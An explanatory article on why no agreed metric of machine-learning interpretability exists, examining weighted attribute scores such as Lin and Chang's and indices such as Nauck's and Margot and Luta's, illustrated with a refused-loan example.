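# Quantifying interpretability: weighted scores for explanation methods and why no metric is agreed

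## What interpretability means and what a score of it would measure

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand why a model gives the outputs it does. A model here is a program that a computer has fitted to past data, such as one a bank uses to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Some models are simple enough to read, but many others combine thousands or millions of numbers in ways that even their developers cannot follow. Researchers have devised explanation methods for these models, which are procedures that produce explanations of what a model does. Researchers have also tried to express interpretability as a number, often by adding up points for various attributes, so that a bank or regulator could rank models or methods, but none of these numbers is generally accepted.

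Interpretability is hard to measure largely because it lacks the record of correct answers used to measure accuracy. To measure a loan model's accuracy, the bank takes old loans that weren't used to build the model and counts how often its predictions match what the borrowers did. Specialists use several accuracy metrics, because turning away a good borrower and lending to a bad one are different mistakes, but all of them rely on the same record of who repaid. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) attributes the lack of consensus on evaluating explanations partly to the fact that anyone can compare predictions with a ground truth, meaning the known correct answers, whereas the quality of an explanation depends on what its users need and expect. Christoph Molnar makes the same point in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*,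 a textbook chapter: real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and researchers can only approximate one by simulating data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) takes that approach and reports significant limitations in nine widely used methods, though constructed cases don't provide correct explanations for predictions about the bank's own applicants.

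People want interpretability in part because accuracy can mislead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. An explanation of one of its decisions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue more generally that people inspect a model's reasoning because goals such as safety or non-discrimination often cannot be fully quantified. The demand for interpretability is therefore strongest where people have failed to quantify a goal, which is some reason to expect interpretability itself to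 be hard to score.

### Three definitions and the measurements they lead to

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". A researcher could apply this definition literally by showing people pairs of explanations and asking them to pick the better one, which is one of the experiments Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest. This test measures how readers judge an explanation, so it would not catch one that reads well but is false.

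Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) follows Biran and Cotton in defining interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". To measure that, a researcher has to know the cause and test whether the observer has understood it. The explanation therefore has to be true, but in practice researchers lack the ground truth to check it against. Drawing on the social sciences, Miller adds that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and that they expect one or two causes, not all of them. A refused applicant who is told every cause of the refusal might understand less than one who is told the cause that separates refusal from approval.

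Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo chose a definition that leads more directly to an experiment. In their 2016 paper, pages of which Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces in the slides *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, they call a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict" its results. They measured correctness by the share of right answers and efficiency by the time taken. Their method summarised large sets of images, and in a pilot study four participants had to place a new photograph in one of six groups, such as red foxes or kit foxes, after seeing the groups presented in various ways. Participants got 87.5% right when they saw typical and atypical examples together, and 75% when they saw only typical ones. But they were quicker with only typical examples, taking 1.04 minutes a question rather than 1.37. The two measures thus ranked the presentations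 in opposite orders, and somebody would have to decide how much accuracy a saved minute is worth. Four people are too few to settle which presentation is better, but that decision would remain even with a larger sample. In *Interpretability*, another chapter of the textbook, Molnar leaves out speed when he paraphrases the definition as the degree to which a person can "consistently predict the model's result".

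The three measurements can disagree. A loan clerk might notice that the bank's model refuses nearly everyone under 25 and learn to predict its decisions almost without error, even though the model actually uses the length of the applicant's credit history, which tends to be short in young people. The clerk would do very well on a test of prediction but fail a test of causes, and a leaflet telling customers that the model decides by age might still score well for clarity. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) conclude that being able to predict a model's output is necessary for interpretability but not enough for it. They also point out that nobody can test prediction on every possible input. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, so any real test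 uses a sample of inputs, and the score depends in part on which inputs the researcher picks.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that there was little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) still found no agreed formal definition, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls the formal conditions that make a model interpretable an open question. For *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 17% of the papers proposed a new evaluation metric, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. These percentages are approximate, since the team checked just 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but new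 metrics still seem to have been more common than formal definitions.

### One refused loan and four ways to explain it

Suppose the bank has refused an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and owes £8,000 to other lenders. The simplest explanation is a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a decision. In this tree, the bank lends to anyone who earns at least £45,000, and to people who earn less only if their other debts are £5,000 or less. Anyone can follow the tree to see why the applicant was refused and work out what the model would decide for everybody else.

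LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the applicant's details and runs each one through the loan model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, counting the copies most like the applicant more heavily, and lists the few features that matter most. For example, the list might show that low income counted towards refusal and a long time in one job counted against it.

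*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for the applicant and divides it among the features. If the average risk of default is 20% and this applicant's is 70%, SHAP might attribute 40 points of the difference to income, 15 to debts and minus 5 to a steady job. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. Lundberg and Lee borrowed this rule from game theory, where it is called the Shapley value.

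*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as one that names a change in the facts that would have changed the decision. For example, the bank refused the loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest that works, but several counterfactuals can be true at once. Under the tree above, the applicant could also have got the loan by paying the other debts down to £5,000.

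Researchers commonly sort explanations by three pairs of attributes, which Molnar sets out in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*. Interpretability is intrinsic when people can understand the model from its structure, and post hoc when a separate procedure produces the explanation after training. A global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model, and a local one covers a single prediction. A model-specific method works for only one kind of model, while a model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

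| Explanation of the refusal | Intrinsic or post hoc | Global or local | Model-specific or model-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree that is itself the loan model | Intrinsic | Global | Model-specific |
| Small decision tree fitted to the answers of a complex loan model | Post hoc | Global | Model-agnostic |
| LIME | Post hoc | Local | Model-agnostic |
| SHAP | Post hoc | Local | Depends on the version |
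| Counterfactual | Post hoc | Local | Model-agnostic in principle |

The decision tree needs two rows because it can either be the loan model or imitate it. A tree that is the model cannot misdescribe it, but a tree that imitates a more complex model may give the wrong reason for this applicant, or even the wrong answer. SHAP is hard to place because Lundberg and Lee describe versions that work on any model as well as faster ones for particular kinds of model. For example, if the model is a weighted sum and the features are assumed to be independent, the share SHAP assigns to income is the model's weight on income multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the average. Anyone who wants to give SHAP a mark for being model-agnostic therefore has to specify which version they are scoring.

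The pairs are also not independent. Alangari, Menai and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Evaluation Methods for Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that no method can be both intrinsic and model-agnostic, because an intrinsic method relies on the model's own structure. Only six of the eight combinations of the three pairs can therefore occur. More important for scoring, the attributes describe how an explanation is produced and what it covers, not whether anyone understands it. A LIME explanation that lists three features has the same entries in the table as one that lists three hundred, though Ribeiro and colleagues say that no user could reasonably follow hundreds of contributing features.

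### A model, a method and an explanation are different things to score

An interpretability score may describe the loan model, LIME as a method, or the single explanation LIME produced for the refused applicant. The depth of a decision tree, for example, is a property of a model. Molnar lists the properties of explanation methods separately from those of individual explanations. The properties of methods include portability (the range of models a method can handle) and the computing time needed. The properties of individual explanations include comprehensibility and faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does (Molnar and many others call it fidelity).

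A high score for a method does not guarantee a high score for each explanation it produces. LIME is highly portable regardless of the applicant, but its faithfulness can vary from one applicant to another because it uses a weighted sum, which is a linear approximation of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. A bank that chose LIME for its high scores as a method would still not know whether the explanation in a particular applicant's letter was right.

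LIME's own formula keeps apart two things that later scores often run together. It selects the explanation *g* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here L is how much *g* misrepresents the loan model *f* near the applicant, π sets what counts as near, and Ω is the complexity of *g*, for instance the number of features with a non-zero weight. Ribeiro and colleagues call Ω a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability". A count of features is a proxy measure, a quantity that stands in for human understanding and that a computer can calculate without people. It may be a good stand-in, but the formula is not evidence of that.

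### What an agreed metric would need

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to measures of fairness in computer science, and most of its argument also applies to interpretability. Some traditions of measurement require everyone to agree on what a concept means before anyone scores it. Jacobs and Wallach think this is impractical for contested concepts and require only that researchers state which meaning they are using. By that standard, each of the three definitions above could have its own score. A single agreed metric would require a shared definition, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that in fairness, disputes over formulas are really disagreements about values, which a better formula would not resolve.

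The score would also have to be reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, far too large a difference to reflect a change in the teaching. Explanations can also vary between runs. LIME works from a random sample, so a second run may produce a different list of features for the same applicant. People's ratings of explanations can be unreliable too. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), about 24 people rated each explanation on five dimensions. The five ratings correlated strongly enough for the researchers to average them into one score, but individual raters agreed little with one another, and even the averages over all raters were only modestly reliable.

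A reliable score can still be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that some US health programmes used to find the patients in greatest need of care. The software predicted patients' costs and treated them as needs. Black patients had cost less at the same level of need because they had had less access to care, and they made up only 18% of the patients selected. The number of rules in a model could mislead in a similar way if readers found ten familiar rules easier to understand than four obscure ones. The usual check on validity is to compare a new measure with an established one, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement is falsely reassuring if nobody has validated the established measure. Two interpretability scores that both count rules will agree whether or not either is related to understanding. Validity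 also depends on how a score combines its parts. Adding up weighted points assumes that a gain on one attribute makes up for a loss on another at a fixed rate, and that assumption needs evidence as much as the choice of attributes does.

Comparability across models may be the hardest requirement. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with a model that relies on few prototypes, typical past cases to which it likens a new one. Counting would score eight features and eight past borrowers the same, though a borrower carries far more information than a feature. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest that a specialist may be able to read a small network of probabilities where a lay person would prefer a short list of weighted features, so the same two explanations could rank differently for the bank's analysts and for its customers. Comparing published results is also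 difficult. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys of the field and found the same metric name attached to different definitions, and different names for the same property. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), David Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and concluded that the lack of consensus limits comparison between studies.

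Some researchers respond to these difficulties by scoring explanation methods on their attributes, or by computing an index from a model's measured properties, with weights they choose themselves. Others leave the weights to whoever has to make the choice. Critics of any total score can cite Zachary Lipton's argument that "interpretability" covers several different things. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation by how much they involve real people and real tasks, and hold that computed measures should be based on experiments with people. Barbiero and colleagues would start with formally testable conditions on the model. Newer work uses language models to assign the scores.

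## Scoring explanation methods by their attributes

The easiest way to score interpretability is to take labels such as "global" or "post hoc", assign points to each and add them up. Lin and Chang (2021), in *Towards interpreting ML-based automated malware detection models*, did this for malware detectors, which are programs that decide whether software is malicious. An analyst who gets a warning from a detector wants to know what in the software triggered it, and many papers propose ways to explain this. Lin and Chang wanted to compare these papers but found little to compare them by. In their summary table of 24 works, they mark only nine as having fidelity, their word for faithfulness. They therefore based their score on the kind of explanation each paper offers, which a reader can find out for almost any paper.

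### Eleven labels and their points

Lin and Chang took four attributes from Molnar's taxonomy. Three are the pairs that sort the loan explanations above: intrinsic or post hoc, global or local, and model-specific or model-agnostic. The fourth is the kind of result a method produces, for which there are five labels:

- A feature summary statistic gives numbers for the features, such as the share of the risk that SHAP assigns to income.
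- A feature summary visualisation shows information of that sort as a plot.
- Model internals are parts of the model itself, such as the weights in a weighted sum.
- A data point is a real or invented case, such as a counterfactual applicant who earns £45,000.
- An intrinsically interpretable model is one that people can read. It may be the original model or a stand-in fitted to a black box, meaning a model too complex to follow.

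With two labels for each pair, this makes eleven, and each label has a fixed number of points.

| Points | Labels | Lin and Chang's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Intrinsically interpretable model | Its structure usually gives a global and steady explanation without any extra method |
| 2 | Feature summary statistic; feature summary visualisation | They explain outcomes, but sometimes only in particular cases |
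| 2 | Model internals; model-specific; global; intrinsic | They are tied to particular models, but can explain those models very well |
| 2 | Model-agnostic; post hoc | They skip the model's inner structure, but sometimes do as well as model-specific methods |
| 1 | Local; data point | They rarely give a comprehensive picture of the model |

The score of a single work *j* is the sum of the points *w(i)* for every label that applies to it:

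W(j) = Σ w(i)

Lin and Chang also sorted the works into types, such as image-based or rule-based. The score of a type *k* is the average over the *m* works that belong to it:

I(k) = (1/m) Σ W(j)

A reader can label a paper's attributes without running any code, so the comparison can include papers that report no tests of their explanations. Lin and Chang would have preferred to score properties such as faithfulness and consistency, but too few of the papers included measurements of them. They list the points and show how they reached each work's total, so anyone who thinks a global explanation deserves 3 points can recalculate the totals.

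Lin and Chang say that the weights are "set by our own experience" and that they could not derive exact values because experimental validation is lacking, but they defend the values as a reasonable default. They are confident that readable models should have the highest weights and that local explanations and data points should have the lowest. They see no common standard for comparing the other eight labels, so they give each a weight of 2.

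### What came out on top

The highest-scoring work was NODENS, a malware detector built on a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Lin and Chang attribute its score to the random forest being interpretable and giving a global explanation. But *Methods Overview*, a newer chapter of Molnar's textbook, uses the random forest as its example of what a developer gives up by choosing an interpretable model such as logistic regression. Each tree may be readable, but a person would have to follow all of them to understand the result of the vote. Without the 3 points for an intrinsically interpretable model, NODENS might not have come first.

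The lowest-scoring work turns files into images and classifies the images with a neural network. Lin and Chang attribute its low score to an explanation that is only local and model-agnostic. Being model-agnostic can't have lowered the score under their scheme, because model-agnostic and model-specific methods both earn 2 points.

Reformulation-based methods, which rewrite a model in a form that is easier to explain, had the highest average score of any type, at 13. Lin and Chang describe only one work of this type, so the average seems to be the score of a single paper. In that paper, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon took a model that flags unusual data, rewrote it as a neural network and traced its predictions back through the network to the input features. Lin and Chang list only image and text collections as its data, none of them malware. They also mark the work as lacking fidelity and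 note that it contains no detailed evaluation of interpretability for malware. These limitations don't lower its score because none of the eleven labels covers them.

Lin and Chang then explain the order of the types by factors that were not used to calculate the scores. They say that methods based on a program's behaviour while it runs score higher than methods based on its code because features taken from code are often redundant, noisy or deliberately disguised. That may well be true, but none of the labels they scored covers noise. Similarly, they say that image-based methods score low because people cannot make sense of greyscale pictures of software, although the scheme gives 2 points for a visualisation whether or not anyone can understand it. They also conclude from the individual scores that researchers should use interpretable models, but they could hardly have reached a different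 conclusion after giving those models the most points.

### Scoring the refused loan

Applying the scheme to the explanations of the refused loan makes the weakness easier to see. The table below gives each explanation one label per attribute.

| Explanation | Intrinsic or post hoc | Specific or agnostic | Global or local | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree that is itself the loan model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 (interpretable model) | 9 |
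| Small decision tree fitted to a black box | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 (interpretable model) | 9 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 (summary statistic) | 7 |
| Counterfactual | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 (data point) | 6 |

The first two columns of points are the same in every row. Intrinsic and post hoc are worth 2 points each, as are model-specific and model-agnostic, so a method that has one label from each pair always gets 4 points from them. Only the scope and the type of result can separate such methods, and the total simplifies to:

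W = 4 + scope + result

Half of the attributes have no effect on the ranking because they give every method the same points. Only scope (1 or 2 points) and result (1, 2 or 3 points) vary, so the total can only be 6, 7, 8 or 9.

One of the two attributes that drop out matters most to the applicant, because only the tree that is itself the loan model is sure to give the true reason for the refusal. Lin and Chang themselves warn that a stand-in model can match a black box closely on one part of the data and diverge widely on another. Yet both trees score 9, and so would a stand-in that got four decisions in ten wrong.

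The size of a decision tree doesn't affect its score in the points scheme either, so a tree with three questions and one with three thousand both get 9. Elsewhere in the survey, though, Lin and Chang rate common methods as low, medium or high on several properties, and they rate the expressive power of a shallow decision tree as high and that of a deep one as low.

The cancelling does have the benefit of protecting the score from some disputes about labels. Molnar observes in *Methods Overview* that the line between intrinsic and post hoc is blurry. When the loan model is a weighted sum, for example, the share that SHAP assigns to income comes straight from the model's weights, although people usually class Shapley values as model-agnostic. Lin and Chang's scheme gives the same total for both ways of labelling this share.

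### How a method can reach 13

A method with one label for each attribute can score at most 9, so the top average of 13 requires extra labels. A global method with one label from each pair has 6 points before its results are counted, and it needs three types of result to add the other 7. A method with fewer types of result can reach 13 only if it is given both labels from at least one pair. The total therefore depends partly on how many labels a scorer is willing to apply.

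Many methods leave room for choice. In the table above, SHAP would score 7, the same as LIME. But its model-specific and model-agnostic versions could together earn it both labels of that pair. Analysts also combine its values across many predictions to describe a whole model, so a scorer could call it global as well as local. It is common to plot the values too, which adds a visualisation. With all of these labels, SHAP gets 13:

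2 (post hoc) + 2 + 2 (specific and agnostic) + 1 + 2 (local and global) + 2 + 2 (statistic and visualisation) = 13

SHAP now scores four points above the decision tree instead of two points below it, even though the explanation in the applicant's letter is the same.

The decision tree could also score 11 instead of 9, because Lin and Chang give learned tree structures as an example of model internals and decision trees as an example of intrinsically interpretable models. LIME's weighted sum also matches the description of a readable stand-in. Using that label instead of "summary statistic" would give LIME 8 points, and using both would give it 10. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* classifies a linear model's weights as both model internals and summary statistics. With both labels and the 3 points for a readable model, a linear model scores 13 instead of 9.

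Extra labels sometimes reflect a real advantage. A method that explains both single decisions and the whole model is more useful than one that does only one or the other. But a linear model does not become easier to understand because its weights fit the definitions of two labels. For the totals to be comparable, scorers would need a rule for when to apply more than one label, and evidence that different people who follow the rule choose the same labels. Lin and Chang do not report checking for such agreement.

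### Adding points assumes equal steps

Adding the points would be a problem even if everyone agreed on the labels. Suppose all experts accept Lin and Chang's order, in which a readable model is better than a feature summary, a feature summary is better than a data point, and a global explanation is better than a local one. This is an ordinal scale, which doesn't show the size of the gaps, just as finishing positions in a race don't show how many seconds separated the runners. Adding and averaging require an interval scale, on which a step of one always means the same amount, like a degree on a thermometer. Lin and Chang's points imply that three steps are worth exactly the same: from a local to a global explanation, from a data point to a feature summary, and from a feature summary to a readable model.

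This assumption is harmless when one method is at least as good as another on every attribute. In the loan table, the tree fitted to a black box beats LIME on both scope and result, so it would score higher under any points that kept the same order. The assumption matters when each method is better on a different attribute. For example, a small tree fitted only to the model's behaviour near the refused applicant has a better type of result than a list that ranks features by their importance across all applicants, while the list has better scope. They tie at 8 only because the steps are assumed to be equal. Other points that kept the same order could put either one first.

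Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, make the assumption more visibly. They scored models that predict how many stars a customer gave a product from the text of the review. Twenty experts rated six models from 1 (most interpretable) to 5 (least interpretable) on simplicity, transparency and explainability. The score of a model combines its average ratings *R* with its number of parameters *P*, the adjustable numbers inside the model:

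Score = 0.2 × (sum of R/R_max over the three criteria) + 0.4 × P/P_max

R_max and P_max are the highest values among the models compared. A higher score means a less interpretable model. Logistic regression scored 0.22, a support vector machine (a more complex classifier) 0.45, a neural network 0.57 and the language model BERT 1.00. Although parameter count has the largest weight, it noticeably affects only BERT's score. BERT has 183.7 million parameters and the neural network has 67,845, so parameter count adds 0.4 to BERT's score and about 0.00015 to the neural network's.

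Most of these classifiers also need a method for turning words into numbers, and the experts did not rate those methods. Atrey and colleagues assigned 0.25 to a simple count of each word, 0.50 to TF-IDF, which adjusts the counts so that words found in most reviews matter less, and 0.75 to Word2Vec, which represents each word by a list of learned numbers. They based these values on "established perceptions" in the field. Such perceptions might support the order, but they are not evidence that the steps are equal or that each should be 0.25. The size of the steps matters because a combined model's score is the sum of its parts. Changing from word counts to TF-IDF adds 0.25, slightly more than replacing logistic regression with a support vector machine. A neural network that uses word counts scores 0.82, so it ranks as more interpretable than logistic regression with Word2Vec, which scores 0.97.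 That ranking might be right, but it depends on the unmeasured values assigned to the word methods.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using only ranks. Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, tested whether more interpretable models were worse at predicting bicycle traffic in four cities. They first ranked the models by type, using an existing scale, and then ranked models of the same type by their number of parameters. They compared interpretability with performance using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, not the gaps between them. Among intrinsically interpretable models, the more interpretable ones tended to predict less well, but this did not hold among black boxes.

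Ranking models by type first makes a linear model with a thousand inputs count as more interpretable than the smallest model of any lower-ranked type, even though Obster and colleagues point out that such a linear model is much harder to interpret than one with a single input. The ranks also apply only to a fixed set of models, since adding a model shifts the ranks of others. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa et al. (2026) compare linear models only with other linear models and trees only with other trees, because they hold that nobody can directly compare interpretability across different kinds of model.

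### Attribute scores after Lin and Chang

Lin and Chang's scheme seems to have had little influence. Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *The Explainability Paradox*, describe it in one sentence of their review of earlier work on malware. No later study appears to have adopted, changed or criticised the weights.

Li and Gadyatskaya report measurements of stability, which the points do not capture. In an earlier study, they tested five global explanation methods on malware detectors, and several had a stability score of zero. Fan and colleagues tested local methods and found stability scores below 0.5 for three of them, including LEMNA, a method designed for security software. Instability matters in practice because analysts group malware into families by similarity, and may assign a program to the wrong family if near-identical programs get very different explanations. Lin and Chang named LEMNA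 among the methods with better results, and they give global methods an extra point over local ones. Both judgements might still be defensible on other grounds.

*Medical priority fusion* (2025) uses a score of this kind to rate the interpretability of its method of the same name, which detects anomalies in prenatal tests. The score has four components: the clarity of rules (weighted 0.3), probabilities (0.25), features (0.25) and clinical relevance (0.2). The weights come from surveys of physicians, which are a better basis than the designers' own experience. The new method scores 80%, compared with 72% for SHAP and 67% for LIME. However, the first component measures the clarity of a decision tree's rules, and the second measures how interpretable a naive Bayes model's probabilities are. LIME and SHAP produce neither, so more than half of the weight is on components that do not suit them.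 Asking physicians for the weights cannot correct for a choice of components that favours one method.

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) proposes the recent scheme most similar to Lin and Chang's. It is meant to help hospitals choose among large pretrained models that work with tables, such as patient records. It scores 45 models on 25 measures grouped under six headings, one of which is interpretability. Every model starts with 10 points on each measure and loses 1 for each relevant property that its documentation does not show. The final score is a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the medical task. The researchers chose this approach because testing every model on dozens of clinical datasets would be a large project in itself. They state that the scores are estimates and do not replace direct measurement.

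Interpretability has four measures in this framework: how clearly a model identifies the important features, how transparent its structure is, how consistent its explanations are for similar patients, and how accurate its explanations of single predictions are. Although these measures are different, all four scores depend only on whether the model offers interpretable outputs or some measure of feature importance. A model gets 10 on every measure if it does and 9 if it doesn't. For predicting iron deficiency, the weights are 5, 4, 5 and 5, which add up to 19, so the interpretability score can only be 190 or 171. Changing the weights would change those two numbers, but there would still be only two possible scores. Of the eight models in the final comparison, one scored 190 and seven scored 171. A hospital might take the 190 to mean that similar patients get similar explanations, although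 nobody has checked this.

The framework's history also shows how much the ranking depends on the labels. In an early version, the researchers relied on general judgement for some models and gave near-maximum scores for properties that the models' own papers did not document. They then reread the original papers and applied the rules uniformly. One measure had no property attached to it, so every model had received full marks for it. The researchers then checked the labels a second time, against independent comparisons and surveys. Three models dropped out of the top eight.

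## Indices built from measured properties of a model

Because two people who apply labels to the same explanation method can reach different totals, some researchers build their scores from properties they can count or calculate, and use weights only to combine the results. For example, anyone who counts the conditions in a given set of rules should get the same number. Most of these scores are for models made of if-then rules, which have obvious features to count. Researchers still have to use judgement to choose what to count, how to turn each count into a score and how to combine the scores.

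### Nauck's index for fuzzy rules

A fuzzy system is a set of rules such as "if income is low and debts are large, refuse", in which a value can fit a word to a degree between 0 and 1. An income of £30,000 might be low to degree 0.8 and high to degree 0.2. Nauck (2003), in *Measuring interpretability in rule-based classification systems*, observed that interpretability was usually the selling point of these systems, but that people often measured only their accuracy. Nauck's index is a product of three factors, which Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, in *Interpretability Indices for Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, set out as follows:

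Nauck index = comp × cov × part

- Complexity (comp) is the number of words for the output divided by the total number of conditions in all the rules. It equals 1 when each output has one rule with one condition.
- Coverage (cov) is a measure of how well the words for an input cover its range. At each value, the degrees to which the *p* words fit add up to a sum *h*. If *h* is 1 or less, it counts as it stands. If it is more than 1, it counts as (p − h)/(p − 1), so both gaps and overlaps lower the result. Coverage is the average over the whole range and over all inputs.
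- Partition (part) is 1/(p − 1), averaged over the inputs. An input with two words gets 1, an input with three gets 0.5 and an input with five gets 0.25.

Suppose the bank describes income as low or high and other debts as small or large, and uses three rules:

- If income is high, lend.
- If income is low and debts are small, lend.
- If income is low and debts are large, refuse.

There are two outputs and five conditions, so complexity is 2/5, or 0.4. Partition is 1 because each input has two words. Coverage is also 1 if the degrees add up to 1 at every level of income and debt, so the index is 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.4.

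If the bank adds a middle word for each input and writes a rule for every combination, it has nine rules and 18 conditions. Complexity falls to 2/18, or 0.11, and partition falls to 0.5, so the index falls to 0.056, a seventh of what it was. The extra words lower the index both through the partition factor and through the additional rules they require.

Anyone can repeat this calculation because all its inputs come from the model, but the formulas contain assumptions about readers. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar write in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems* that three to five fuzzy sets per input are usually convenient, and that psychological studies suggest a limit of about nine. Nauck's partition factor reduces the score by half to three-quarters for using three to five sets. Counting the sets cannot show whether adding a third makes an input half as interpretable.

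### Why a product differs from a sum

Razak and colleagues calculate the index for two standard examples. In the first, three rules set a waiter's tip according to whether the service was poor, good or excellent. With three outputs and three conditions, complexity is 3/3, or 1. The single input has three words, so the index is 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. In the second, a controller balances a seesaw using four inputs with three words each. Its 81 rules have four conditions each, 324 in all, and its output has seven words. Complexity is 7/324, or 0.022, and the index is 0.022 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.011.

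The average of the same three factors would be 0.83 for the tipping rules and 0.51 for the seesaw controller. The controller's score would be more than half that of the tipping rules, because its perfect coverage would count in full no matter how many rules there were. With a product, its score is about 2% of theirs. A factor close to zero brings the whole product close to zero, while in a sum the other factors can make up for it. The product seems more reasonable here, since well-chosen words are little help to someone facing 324 conditions. It would be less reasonable if the low factor mattered little to readers.

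Multiplying factors still involves a choice of weights, but the weights have to be exponents. Doubling one factor for every system doubles every index and leaves the order unchanged, so to make complexity matter more, Nauck would have had to square it or raise it to some other power. Leaving all three factors as they are is a judgement about their relative importance, just as equal weights are in a sum. Halving any one of them has the same effect, so going from two words to three lowers the index as much as doubling the number of conditions.

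Razak and colleagues needed explicit weights when they applied the index to systems with several layers. They replaced the 81 seesaw rules with three linked systems of nine rules each, averaged the indices of the systems within each layer, and gave earlier layers more weight. The index was 0.120 when two small systems fed a third and 0.102 when the three formed a chain. As they expected, both results are far above the original system's 0.011. The three small systems have the same indices in both arrangements (0.083, 0.083 and 0.194), so the difference between 0.120 and 0.102 comes entirely from the layer weights. Because of the averaging, the 27 rules a reader has to follow are never counted together. With all 54 conditions in one complexity factor, the index would be about 0.065, which is six times the original but only about half of 0.120.

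Razak and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of combining the layers may be just as appropriate. They also say it is unclear whether more layers are easier to interpret than more rules in a single layer, and that experiments with users would be needed to find out. In an earlier web poll, reported in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (2009), respondents gave very different opinions about which fuzzy systems were interpretable.

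In their review *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011) distinguish measures of complexity from measures of meaning. Nauck's complexity and partition factors measure complexity, while his coverage factor measures meaning. Researchers had widely adopted simple counts, above all the number of rules, but had no widely accepted measures of meaning. Gacto et al. consider the total number of conditions more complete than the number of rules because it reflects both the number of rules and their length.

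### Margot and Luta's score for rule-based algorithms

Margot and Luta (2021), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-Based Algorithms*, use the total number of conditions as one of the three components of their score. They score the rule-learning algorithm, not just one set of rules, because one component depends on the result of rerunning the algorithm on different data.

Predictivity compares the model's error with that of a trivial baseline that ignores the inputs, for instance by always predicting the average:

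Predictivity = 1 − (error of the model / error of the baseline)

A perfect model gets 1, and a model no better than the baseline gets 0.

Stability is the Dice-Sorensen index, which measures the overlap between the rules that an algorithm learns from two independent samples:

Stability = 2 × (number of shared rules) / (rules in the first set + rules in the second set)

If one sample of old loans yields four rules, another yields six, and three rules appear in both, stability is 2 × 3/(4 + 6) = 0.6. Two samples will rarely give exactly the same cut-off for income, so Margot and Luta first sort numerical values into bins and treat cut-offs in the same bin as equal.

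Simplicity compares the total length of a model's rules, meaning the number of conditions in all of them together, with the shortest total among the algorithms in the comparison:

Simplicity = shortest total length / model's own total length

The interpretability score is a weighted sum of the three components, and Margot and Luta give each a weight of one third. They tested five algorithms on six regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. The table below has their results for Ozone, a dataset for predicting ozone levels from the weather. The last column gives the product of the three components for comparison and is not part of their method.

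| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.066 |
| RuleFit | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| NodeHarvest | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.024 |
| Covering Algorithm | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.129 |
| SIRUS | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.172 |

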